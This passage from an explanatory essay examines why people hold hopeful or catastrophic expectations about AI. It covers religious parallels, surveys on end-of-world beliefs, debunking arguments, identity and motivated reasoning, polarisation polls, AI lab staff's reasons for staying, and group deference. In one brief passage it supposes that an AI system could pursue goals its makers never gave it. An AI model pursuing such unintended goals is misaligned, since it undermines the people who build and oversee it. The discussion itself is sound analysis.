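- **Alienation.** People cannot be at home in the world as it is, because their bodies learn slowly and then die.
- **A new world.** Intelligent machines will fill the universe with thought.
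- **New bodies.** People will enter that world by uploading their minds into machines.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) points out that Moravec and Kurzweil even expect machines to resurrect the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Both men regard the change as inevitable, much as earlier believers trusted in God's plan. Some authors he read fit this religious pattern less closely. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expected people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies.

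Geraci also tried to find out how far the ideas had spread. In his survey of robotics hobbyists, 30 per cent had read at least one of these books, but he recruited through robotics websites, which probably attracted the keenest hobbyists. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people said they had never discussed such claims before. He found clearer signs of influence in politics. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a bill on nanotechnology, and Geraci credits advocacy by him and others with doubling federal spending on it, though Congress may have had other reasons. For his book *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) also studied residents of the online world Second Life, some of whom wished to live there for ever.

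He uses Japan to show that engineers and the public can draw on other religious traditions. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals and workers brought flowers.

In AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, Geraci admits that a scholar of religion may find religion wherever he looks. Syed Mustafa Ali objects that Geraci's analysis leaves out race and colonialism. Geraci doesn't claim that the predictions about AI are false because they resemble religion. His material is mostly about people who expect machines to rescue them by making them immortal, and far fewer of the parallels he found apply to people who expect machines to kill everyone.

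### Singler on hope and despair

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied expectations of both ruin and rescue. According to Geraci and Robinson's introduction, she argues that anxiety is at the root of the hope as well as the fear. She looked for incidents of fear, described the forms they took and related them to the surrounding culture.

For hope, Singler attended a two-day conference at a British university for people interested in transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. About 60 people came, most of them young white men. One speaker said there was a strong ethical duty to end suffering, and that technology could make people happier from birth. Others discussed a future beyond the Earth. When Singler suggested to the organisers that their search for an ultimate good sounded religious, they strongly denied it.

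To study despair, Singler read LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, without taking part. Her chief example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted there in 2010. He argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned the topic and wrote that the post had done psychological damage to some readers. Singler also collected Twitter reactions to a video of a robot leaping over obstacles. Many were jokes about the *Terminator* films. She thinks such fears arise when people perceive a mind where they don't expect to find one.

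A single conference and a notorious forum post can show that these reactions exist, but not how common they are. Singler's "existential despair" covers much more than giving up, including people who joke about killer robots and people who are frightened into donating money. Most of her examples are better described as fear. If anxiety underlies both hope and despair, something else must explain why one person attends the conference and another is frightened by the Basilisk.

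Singler observes that a gloomy story about AI can appeal to people because feeling that they know where AI is heading can be reassuring, even if it is heading somewhere terrible.

### One in three expect the end

Matthew Billet, Cindel White, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan measured what people believe about the end of the world and how those beliefs relate to their views on global risks. Their paper, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, describes six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States, followed by a survey of 1,409 American adults. They preregistered the survey, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

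The End of World Beliefs Scale has 25 items covering five facets: how close the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will, how much personal control people have over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the researchers recruited Catholics, Mainline Protestants, Evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people for the main survey. Participants filled in the scale and then read about one of five kinds of risk, chosen at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They said how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) quotes the three actions from the paper: spending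 10 per cent of US GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

| People who believed more strongly that... | tended to |
|---|---|
| the end is close | see the risk as more severe and support extreme action more |
| humans will cause it | see the risk as more severe and support extreme action more |
| a divine force will cause it | support extreme action less |
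| they have some control over it | tolerate more risk and support extreme action more |
| it will ultimately be good | tolerate more risk and support extreme action more |

News reports highlighted the finding that 28.9 per cent of respondents expected the world to end in their lifetime. The researchers deliberately recruited from six religious groups, so the share among all Americans may differ. Billet says in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some respondents took "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others took it to mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into a utopia.

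More specific questions produce lower figures. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether Jesus would return in their lifetime, 19 per cent of Black, 14 per cent of Hispanic and 8 per cent of white respondents thought it likely. Schubert and colleagues cite two older studies in which a slight majority didn't expect humanity ever to go extinct, and most of those who did thought it was at least 500 years away.

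Evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to expect a divine cause and a good outcome. Nonreligious participants were the least likely to expect either, and thought the end was further away. But most people in every group agreed that humans would play a part in humanity's fate.

Respondents who thought the end was near wanted more done about the risks, which is hard to square with the idea that people who expect the end simply give up. Somebody who accepts the story of extinction by AI presumably believes that the end is close and that humans will cause it, and both beliefs were associated with support for drastic measures. In UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet says that dread of climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change. That may be true of some of them, but his own survey didn't find that pattern.

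The researchers were puzzled that people who thought the end would be good supported extreme action to prevent disasters. Neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking explained this, but the researchers' choice of actions might. A person who looks forward to a new world may want to overthrow the present social order whether or not it prevents a pandemic. The researchers could check by analysing responses about the 10 per cent of GDP separately.

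According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16 per cent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. These shares are fairly large for a survey of attitudes, but most of the variation has other sources.

The survey can't show that the beliefs caused any of it. A woman may read about floods, conclude that climate change is severe and only then start to think that the end is near. Or something else, such as having lived through a disaster, may lead to both opinions. The researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and several other traits, which rules out only those traits as explanations. Participants also answered the questions about the apocalypse before those about risk, which may have made the risks seem worse. An experiment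 could test this by reversing the order for half the participants.

There is even less evidence on AI in particular. Only about a fifth of the sample, some 280 people, would have read about technological risks, which included disinformation as well as AI.

### The argument from resemblance

Some sceptics conclude from all this that fear of AI is religion in disguise, and that nobody else need take it seriously. As an argument, it goes like this:

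1. The belief that AI will destroy humanity resembles religious belief in an apocalypse.
2. People hold such beliefs because they meet a psychological need.
3. So the belief about AI is probably false.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it attacks a belief by explaining where it came from.

The story of human extinction by AI only partly resembles Revelation. Both have a decisive end and people who warn of it, but the extinction story lacks the parts of Revelation that were meant to comfort believers: the judgement, the chosen few and the better world afterwards. The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* compares fear of superintelligence to the coming of Gog and Magog, a final crisis that in Jewish thought leads to redemption by the Messiah. That comparison suits people who expect turmoil and then utopia, but it hardly suits Yudkowsky.

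A true belief can resemble a religious one. Scientists have measured the warming of the climate, yet *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* notes that scholars have described climate change as a "secular or green eschatology".

The premise about psychological need is plausible for some believers, since a story of the end can give a person importance, companions and a purpose. But religious stories most obviously meet the need to survive death. PsyPost reports five studies in which people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were more ready than others to accept end-of-the-world scenarios. A LessWrong user who believes in neither God nor a soul lacks the protection of that belief. In the forum's 2016 survey, about 84 per cent of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views.

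Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. If a man thinks there is a burglar downstairs only because he has watched a frightening film, his fear isn't evidence for or against a burglar, and he would have to look downstairs to find out.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Suppose Ingrid puts the risk from AI at 2 per cent, and raises her estimate to 10 per cent only because several experts are afraid. She then becomes convinced that they would be just as afraid if AI were safe, because the fear meets a need they have. Their fear now has a likelihood ratio of 1, so she should return to 2 per cent, but she has no reason to go lower. If the experts had also given her arguments, she would still have to assess those.

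The investor Marc Andreessen makes a related argument, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out premise by premise. He says that untestable claims are religious speculation, and that the claim that AI will destroy humanity is untestable. He also finds the claim contradictory because it describes systems clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough to be derailed by a bug or by blindly following a rule.

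Nobody can safely test the claim that superintelligence will kill everyone, or the claim that it won't. But researchers can test some of the intermediate steps, such as whether current systems pursue goals that nobody gave them. Being good at achieving a goal is also different from having the goal that one's makers wanted, so a system could be superintelligent and still pursue the wrong goal. A chess program, for example, can beat any human even though it has no goal of making the game enjoyable for its opponent.

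People may accept a story on less evidence than usual if it is gripping, gives them an important part and has a familiar religious shape. They can correct for this by breaking the claim into steps, asking what supports each one, and deciding in advance what evidence would make them think it less likely. A believer who sets a new date each time the predicted one passes, as some religious groups have done, is no longer letting evidence affect the belief.

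### Wanting to live for ever

The same argument works at least as well against optimism. The story of abundance resembles religious promises of heaven, including immortality and the resurrection of the dead. Almost everyone would like to avoid dying, so by the sceptics' reasoning the story is probably false.

In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci thinks the parallels with religious prophecy cast doubt on the promise of immortal robot bodies, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But he grants that Moravec and Kurzweil have better evidence than a prophet who reports a dream, since anyone can chart the progress of computers. His stronger objections are to that evidence, since exponential growth can't continue indefinitely and a program that suggests replies to emails is a long way from a godlike machine.

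Geraci wrote in 2018 that Moravec's vision seemed little closer than it had in the 1980s. Nobody has uploaded a mind since then, but AI systems have reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so someone who had rejected the whole vision as wishful thinking would have been wrong about at least part of it.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, has warned of "pessimism-aversion", the tendency to look away from bad prospects. Trapani (2024), in *Like the Web Is Part of the Spider*, doubts that the European Union or the United States could lead the world in containing AI, and asks whether Suleyman is showing the same tendency. He may be, but wishful thinking is hard to prove, and it would not affect whether European or American leadership could contain AI.

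The critics' story also meets a need, since it lets people stop worrying about extinction and gives them someone to be angry with, but that isn't evidence against it either.

### Predictions that failed

Another argument against the warnings relies on history. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists earlier fears that technology would destroy civilisation: industrial war, nuclear war, pollution and the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, and global warming. Civilisation has survived so far, so perhaps people should expect it to survive AI too. The article adds that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning.

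The magazine dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years after the First World War, when writers everywhere worried that ever more destructive weapons would end civilisation. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), poison gas wipes out the population of Europe. In Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, a historian of doomsday beliefs dates the idea of a man-made apocalypse later, to the nuclear arms race of the 1940s and 1950s. The philosopher Émile Torres uses the term "existential mood" for a period's general sense of how vulnerable humanity is to extinction.

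It isn't obvious how many of these predictions failed. Mass starvation from overpopulation didn't arrive when predicted, which is a clear failure. But people who feared another industrial war were right that it would come and that aircraft would bomb cities, though civilisation survived. Many people who warned about nuclear weapons described what would happen if there was a nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Global warming is still happening. Some warnings may also have helped prevent what they described. Palladium notes that fear of war led to the League of Nations and to a treaty limiting warships, though neither prevented the Second World War.

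Suppose all five fears on the list count as failures. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate for the next case. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, its chance of happening next time is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After five predicted catastrophes have failed to occur, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one will occur at 1 ÷ 7, or about 14 per cent. After 50 failed predictions, the chance is 1 ÷ 52, or about 2 per cent. The rule initially treats every possible rate of catastrophe as equally likely, which favours those who predict disaster, and the result depends heavily on what counts as a separate prediction. But even taken at face value, a short list of false alarms doesn't show that the next risk is negligible.

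People can count such failures only if they survive. Imagine 1,000 dangerous worlds that each face five threats, each with a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction. About 328 of these worlds survive all five. If the chance were 1 per cent per threat, about 951 of 1,000 worlds would survive. Historians in every surviving world would find five warnings of extinction and no extinctions, whether their world had been dangerous or safe.

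Survival may still be some evidence that the historians' world is safe. Of the 1,279 surviving worlds, 951 are safe, so a historian who did not know which kind she lived in could put the chance that hers is safe at 74 per cent. That is higher than the 50 per cent she would have started with, but much less reassuring than a perfect record sounds. Philosophers disagree about whether people can reason this way when they know of only one humanity.

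People who are worried about AI can overstate this selection effect, which hides only disasters that leave nobody to record them. If 20 per cent risks of extinction had been common, there would probably also have been many smaller catastrophes that killed, say, a tenth of humanity and that survivors could have counted. Most of the fears on Palladium's list were of civilisation collapsing, which would have left many people alive to confirm that the warnings had been right.

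## Identity: when a forecast becomes part of who someone is

Someone who accepts a forecast about AI may also start to see herself as having a role in it. A person who believes AI will probably kill everyone may come to think of herself as one of the few who saw it coming, and giving up the forecast would then mean giving up part of her identity. The same can happen to a programmer who expects AI to cure most diseases and thinks of himself as one of the people making that happen.

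A view becomes part of someone's identity when she thinks it is true and also relies on it to understand what sort of person she is and whom she belongs with. She may still be right, and have excellent reasons, but she now has a second motive for not changing her mind.

### What a person would lose

Bayes' rule specifies how far people should move their estimates, but it doesn't account for the possible drawbacks of moving them. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) gives the examples of a scientist who retracts a cherished hypothesis and a politician who breaks with their party. Fear of ostracism, or of admitting an error, can make people resist evidence. The paper treats this resistance as a response to real drawbacks rather than a basic flaw in human reasoning.

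Suppose an accountant and Priya, a campaigner, both put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 30 per cent, and both read a paper that ought to lower their estimates to 10. The accountant can easily change his mind. Priya runs a group that wants to pause AI, shares a flat with two of its members and no longer speaks to her brother because he laughed at the group. If she changes her mind, she may lose her job and her friends, and she will owe her brother an apology.

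Having a lot to lose doesn't prove that Priya is biased, since she may have started the group because she had studied the evidence with unusual care. Her reaction to good news is a better sign of bias, because anyone who fears a catastrophe should be glad to learn that it is less likely. If she is disappointed, she probably wanted something from the forecast besides accuracy. An optimist can try the same test by asking whether he would want to know about a serious danger in a product he had built. Another sign is taking criticism of one's argument as an insult. These signs can mislead, because a campaigner who has heard many false reassurances may react wearily to a true one.

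### The two labels

By 2008, people on internet forums who expected oil to run out and society to collapse were using the word "doomer". Ten years later, users of the forum 4chan drew a cartoon Doomer, a man in his twenties who had stopped trying. The word therefore suggests giving up, so it poorly describes people who campaign against superintelligence.

Benjamin Noys, a critic of accelerationism, made the word a term in cultural theory after borrowing it from a science fiction writer. Supporters of the AI version chose its name themselves. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos introduced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022. *Forbes* later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. E/acc began among a group of friends, and according to Know Your Meme, its founders took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with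 the boys".

Observers disagree about whether doomers like their label. An opinion piece in The Blaze, which is hostile to them, claims that they proudly reclaim it from their critics. The forum post *some reasons to not say doomer* gives the impression that outsiders use the word much more than the people it describes. Some people do call themselves doomers. According to Dazed, Emmett Shear did so in August 2023, three months before he briefly ran OpenAI. The magazine also reproduces a post whose writer claimed to be both a doomer and "basically e/acc on literally everything" except attempts to build the most advanced AI. These seemingly opposite labels can both fit someone who welcomes faster progress in almost every technology but fears one.

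The forum post borrows an argument from the investor Paul Graham, who thinks people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity. A label like "doomer" makes a conclusion drawn from evidence part of the identity of the person who reached it. The label is also vague. The post's writer had assumed it meant someone who put the risk above about 80 per cent, but heard several other definitions after asking around at a party. *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes people who think extinction plausible enough to be worth preventing from people who think it highly probable. If both groups are called "doomers", a critic who shows that extinction is not highly probable may think she has answered everyone, when she has answered only the second group.

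Labels also tempt people to diagnose their opponents. In *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Clarke suggests that the public dislikes accelerationism because it feels "vaguely psychopathic". Some accelerationists, quoted by Salon (2024), contend that slowing AI down causes deaths and is therefore a form of murder. The claim about deaths deserves an answer, since delaying a cure would let people die, and the answer depends on how likely the cure and the catastrophe are. But people who have been called murderers may be unwilling to discuss those likelihoods.

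### Identity-protective cognition

Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, describes a tendency to credit or dismiss evidence according to what most people in one's group believe. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, explains it roughly as follows:

1. A factual question, such as whether gun control reduces crime, becomes a badge of membership in a group.
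2. A member who gives the wrong answer may lose the trust of people she depends on, while her private opinion has almost no effect on crime.
3. So she readily accepts evidence for her group's answer and looks hard for faults in the rest, usually without noticing.
4. If she is good at reasoning, she is better at finding the faults.

Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, reported that the people who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking were the most likely to reason in line with their ideology. This implies that education could make disputes tied to identity worse.

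Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested the idea with a table of invented results. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the task:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 |

Kahan and colleagues gave some participants figures about a skin cream and others the same figures about gun control. In one version, crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with gun control (75 per cent) and in 107 of 128 cities without it (84 per cent). The cities with gun control did better, though gun control looks harmful at first glance because 223 is much more than 107. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, which reversed the correct answer. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream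 question. On gun control, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between the two political sides was widest among the most numerate.

Later researchers could not confirm that last result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test on five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. More numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not the answer suited their side. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that more numerate people were less biased overall, but could not determine whether numeracy affected how far people favoured their own side.

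Step 4 is therefore doubtful, but steps 1 to 3 are better supported. Stagnaro and colleagues still found that people read a table more accurately when its result agreed with their politics, even after accounting for their prior beliefs.

People can trust some evidence more than other evidence without protecting their identity. A woman who has read 20 good studies showing that gun control works is right to be suspicious of one that shows the opposite. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) avoids this problem. A participant first gives an estimate that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. She then receives a message that the true figure is higher or lower, and judges whether the source is reliable. By her own account both messages are equally likely to be true, so she has no reason to trust one more. If she mostly trusts the one that favors her side, her prior beliefs can't explain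 it.

Researchers could not run this test on the chance of extinction, because there is no true figure to reveal. But they could ask doomers and accelerationists how many security incidents AI companies reported last year, correct their answers, and see which corrections each group trusts.

### Liberals, conservatives and the end of humanity

In April 2023, YouGov surveyed 20,810 American adults and found that 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). Liberals and conservatives hardly differed that year. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals has since grown.

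| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

A commenter in the forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* thought the wording of YouGov's question probably biased the results. But if the wording stayed the same, it should have affected both groups in both years, so it can't easily explain why only liberals changed.

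Identity-protective cognition could explain the gap between liberals' and conservatives' concern. Party leaders have given their supporters cues. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Donald Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the race, The Blaze reported. A liberal may now feel that worrying about AI is what people like her do. But conservatives' concern didn't fall, as it might have if staying calm had become a way to show loyalty. Perhaps alarming news raised everyone's concern and Trump's reassurance then lowered conservatives' again. Data from only two dates can't show whether the gap opened before or after the politicians took sides.

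Liberals may have trusted the government less in 2026, under a Republican president, than in 2023, under a Democrat. Someone who thinks the president is reckless has reason to expect a dangerous technology to go worse. This explanation doesn't assume that liberals were expressing loyalty to a group or misreading evidence.

Other complaints about AI may also have made people more worried about extinction. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned in 2026 about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Someone who has come to dislike AI because of data centres may answer every question about it more gloomily. Alternatively, liberals may have become more worried because they started using AI more. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63 per cent of frequent users were concerned about AI ending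 humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used it. Greater use would explain the trend only if liberals had taken up AI much faster than conservatives.

The division looks smaller in other surveys. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. In the Politico poll reported by The Blaze, 17 per cent of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two sides differed more on policy, with 58 per cent of the left and 44 per cent of the right in favour of a pause. That September, Sanders appeared at a Washington forum on AI with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, so people looking to politicians for their side's opinion would have found two different opinions on the right.

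An experiment could separate these explanations better than another poll. Researchers could give people the same warning about AI, telling half that it came from Sanders and half that it came from Bannon. If people responded more to the name than to the warning, party loyalty would be a good explanation. Kahan's remedy is to prevent facts from becoming symbols of a group, and by that standard a campaigner who presents AI safety as a progressive cause is taking a risk.

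### What each side has to offer

People who expect catastrophe can feel that they know something their neighbours have missed. They also have a mission, and their willingness to face a terrible possibility can seem morally serious. The Blaze's columnist mocks this by describing a world in which those who see the danger get to lock up everyone else's technology. The feeling of special knowledge is an especially risky reward because disagreement can strengthen it, when believers take other people's calm as confirmation that few see the danger. But scientists who discover a real danger early also know something that others don't, and they feel important too.

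Accelerationists take pride in building things that other people use, and they often make money from it. They can also see themselves as contributors to progress, like the inventors of vaccines and electric light. Like their opponents, they claim a moral purpose, because they believe that faster AI will save lives. An investor whose shares rise with each new model can sincerely believe this, but he also has a financial reason not to examine the belief too closely.

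These rewards may keep people from changing their minds, but they don't always predict who is worried. Another YouGov survey found that 43 per cent of Americans who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, about the same as the 41 per cent of all adults. If pride in building technology protected people from worry, the technology workers should have been less concerned, although many of them have never built anything like an AI model.

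### Working on something one thinks is dangerous

Some laboratory staff have the rewards of both sides, with a high salary, interesting work and the sense of protecting humanity. Training in science may not make them impartial. Kahan (2015) asks whether scientists also reason to protect their identities, and notes that sociologists have long documented how institutional ties shape what researchers observe. But staff who say their own work could kill everyone have accepted a very unwelcome belief. If they are fooling themselves, they are more likely to be wrong about what follows from that belief than about the belief itself.

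Their usual justification for staying is "better us than others". Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not my company does.
2. My company is more careful than whoever would take its place.
3. By staying at the front, it can make the outcome safer.
4. This does more good than the harm it causes by speeding up the race.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed by late July, gives the first premise some support. The signatories state that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His colleague Shantanu Jain, quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI progress*, thought that companies and countries gain by speeding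 up even if humanity would do better with slower change. If they are right, it is consistent for an employee to work at full speed while asking for a slowdown that applies to everyone.

The signatories asked the government to support work on the tools that would make it possible to slow AI development. Many people thought they had asked for more. Gold (2026), for example, reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that they wanted the government to slow development itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories with very different opinions. Danny Sawyer of Google preferred having a plan to panicking, though he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

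In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi takes the letter as proof that many employees are terrified. But he also praises its organisers for wording that let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks, which makes a signature poor evidence of terror. According to a count he relays, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter or been too busy.

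Critics say that "better us than others" is a rationalisation for what people already wanted to do. Staff at every company can use it, though only one company can be the most careful. They also have a financial motive to accept it, because it justifies keeping their salaries. The premise that others will build the technology anyway is partly self-fulfilling. Salon's writer goes further and holds the loudest doomers disproportionately responsible for starting the race.

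The staff can correctly reply that a convenient argument may still be sound. Whether this one is depends largely on how much an extra competitor speeds things up. Suppose that if a careful company stays out, a careless one builds superintelligence with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the careful company joins the race, it has an even chance of winning, and the risk is 12 per cent if it does. The overall risk falls to (½ × 12%) + (½ × 20%) = 16%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds 6 percentage points, the risk is 22 per cent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. The break-even point is an increase of 4 points, and nobody knows whether the real increase is larger or smaller.

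The calculation is different for an individual employee, because her company would replace her. She may argue that she should stay because her replacement would be less worried. But if she is that easy to replace, she probably isn't making the company much safer. The argument works better for someone whose safety research few others could do, such as Evan Hubinger, than for someone training increasingly capable models, as Jacob Coxon did before he resigned.

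Signing the letter is weak evidence against the charge of rationalisation. Dario Amodei signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so their staff risked little. Employees at Meta, which declined to comment, may have needed more courage to sign. An engineer who wants to know whether she is rationalising could write down now what would make her leave, such as her company breaking a particular safety promise, and give the note to a friend. If the company breaks the promise and she finds a new reason to stay, the friend can show her the note.

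## How communities sustain expectations and affect their members

The engineer who gave a friend a note saying what would make her leave her company took a sensible precaution, but it may fail if the friend works there too and lives in the same house. He may accept her new reason for staying because he needs a reason to stay too. People check their opinions against those of the people around them, so a group can hold the same expectation for years without anyone trying to maintain it.

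### Ten estimates from two people

Sofia, a newcomer at a dinner, thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Ten people there each tell her they put it at 50 per cent. She thinks a careful person is twice as likely to reach such a high estimate if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so each independent estimate should double her odds. Ten would multiply them by 1,024, raising her estimate to 98 per cent.

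But only two of the guests, Amara and Jonas, worked out the figure independently. The other eight took it from them. Sofia should therefore double her odds only twice, to 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent.

The eight weren't necessarily foolish, since most people have to rely on someone. Their views may even deserve a little weight of their own if they checked the reasoning and found no mistakes. Sofia can find out whether they did by asking each guest how they got the figure. The guests' agreement should have made her suspicious, because experts disagree so widely that ten people working separately would be very unlikely to all arrive at 50.

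Amara can make the same mistake about her own estimate. If she hears nine other people say 50 per cent, she may become surer of it, although eight of them are repeating what she and Jonas told them. Talk about a danger can make people respond more strongly than the original information would have, which researchers call social amplification. Talk can also make a danger seem smaller.

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), by the rationalist Ozy Brennan, describes how this kind of deference develops among people who pride themselves on thinking independently. Many rationalists distrust mainstream experts but doubt that they can do better alone, so they look for someone who seems able to. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan that they "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Effective altruists also often defer to more experienced members,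 and have criticised themselves for it.

Bad leaders can exploit the habit. When a follower objected to one group leader's behaviour, the leader would ask several others what they thought, then send only someone who agreed with him to talk to her. She would hear only from that person, even if three others had agreed with her.

### Who leaves, who joins and who gets admired

A group's average estimate can rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten members put the risk at 60 per cent and ten put it at 20, for an average of 40. Six of the members at 20 per cent then leave, and six newcomers who put it at 60 replace them. The average is now 52. Someone who saw only the two averages might think that new evidence had persuaded the group.

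A community can lose its doubters without driving them out, because a researcher who decides that AI is fairly safe has less reason to work on AI safety. Recruitment also often favors people inclined to share the community's expectations. Many rationalists found the community through the Sequences, a series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky about how to think better. Brennan says that the essays implicitly promise readers a place in a small elite that will shape humanity's future, and that they attract people who badly want such a place.

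Groups also admire commitment, such as a student's decision to abandon his degree to work on AI safety. If a friend of his then lowers her estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 5 per cent, she seems to be telling him that he made a mistake. She may keep quiet, and the others will continue to hear only the higher estimates. A group can counteract this by admiring people who disagree, and Brennan credits Yudkowsky with choosing to spend time with such people. A good test of a group is whether members keep their friends after publicly lowering their estimates.

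### Companies and investors

The same processes affect optimists. Suppose ten investors put money into an AI company at the same valuation, but only two studied its technology and the others followed them. Anyone who counts ten endorsements is making Sofia's mistake. The valuation also mostly reflects the opinions of people who like the company, because an investor who thinks a private company is overvalued can refuse to buy its shares but usually has no easy way to bet against it.

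The staff are a selected group too. People who think advanced AI is impossible seldom apply to build it, and those who come to think it is too dangerous may resign, as Jacob Coxon did. The employees who remain are therefore, on average, a little more comfortable with the work. They can gain status by working weekends to meet a launch date, and may seem half-hearted if they question the date. Employees whose shares haven't vested have another reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

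Companies soon learn from customers whether a product is good, but sales provide very little evidence about whether a much more capable successor will be safe. Optimistic beliefs about its safety can go uncorrected for as long as pessimistic ones. Confidentiality makes it even harder for outsiders to correct these beliefs. The outside evaluators whom Dario Amodei wants in every AI company could help, provided the companies don't pick only people who already agree with them.

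### The flood that didn't come

Much of what psychologists think about how groups cope with a failed prediction comes from a study of one small group near Chicago. Its leader, a housewife named Dorothy Martin, believed that extraterrestrials guided her hand to write messages. According to these messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers. No saucer came, and early on the 21st Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that the flood would not happen. Members then contacted newspapers to share the news.

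The psychological study *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes a group that mostly avoided publicity until its prediction failed, and then began seeking converts. It attributes this change to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy can escape the discomfort by admitting that he was wrong, but that is painful. Convincing other people would make it easier for him to go on believing.

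They expected this only under five conditions:

1. The believer is deeply convinced.
2. He has done something for the belief that is hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and he knows it.
5. Other believers support him.

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly checked this account against old UFO magazines and a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. He concludes that the main claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false and that its authors knew it.

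| | *When Prophecy Fails* | Kelly's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting before the date | Very little, apart from a short effort in August and September | Magazine articles, plans for a book and attempts to convert teenagers, continuing into December |
| The researchers' part | They influenced the group as little as they could | Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and a paid observer faked messages from aliens |
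| Afterwards | Committed members mostly kept their belief | The group dissolved, and Martin said she hadn't really expected a physical rescue |

The psychologists also judged similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when first predicted, she spent an hour and a half explaining it to an air force sergeant. The psychologists treated the salesman's visit as part of a period with little recruiting and the sergeant's as an example of vigorous recruiting.

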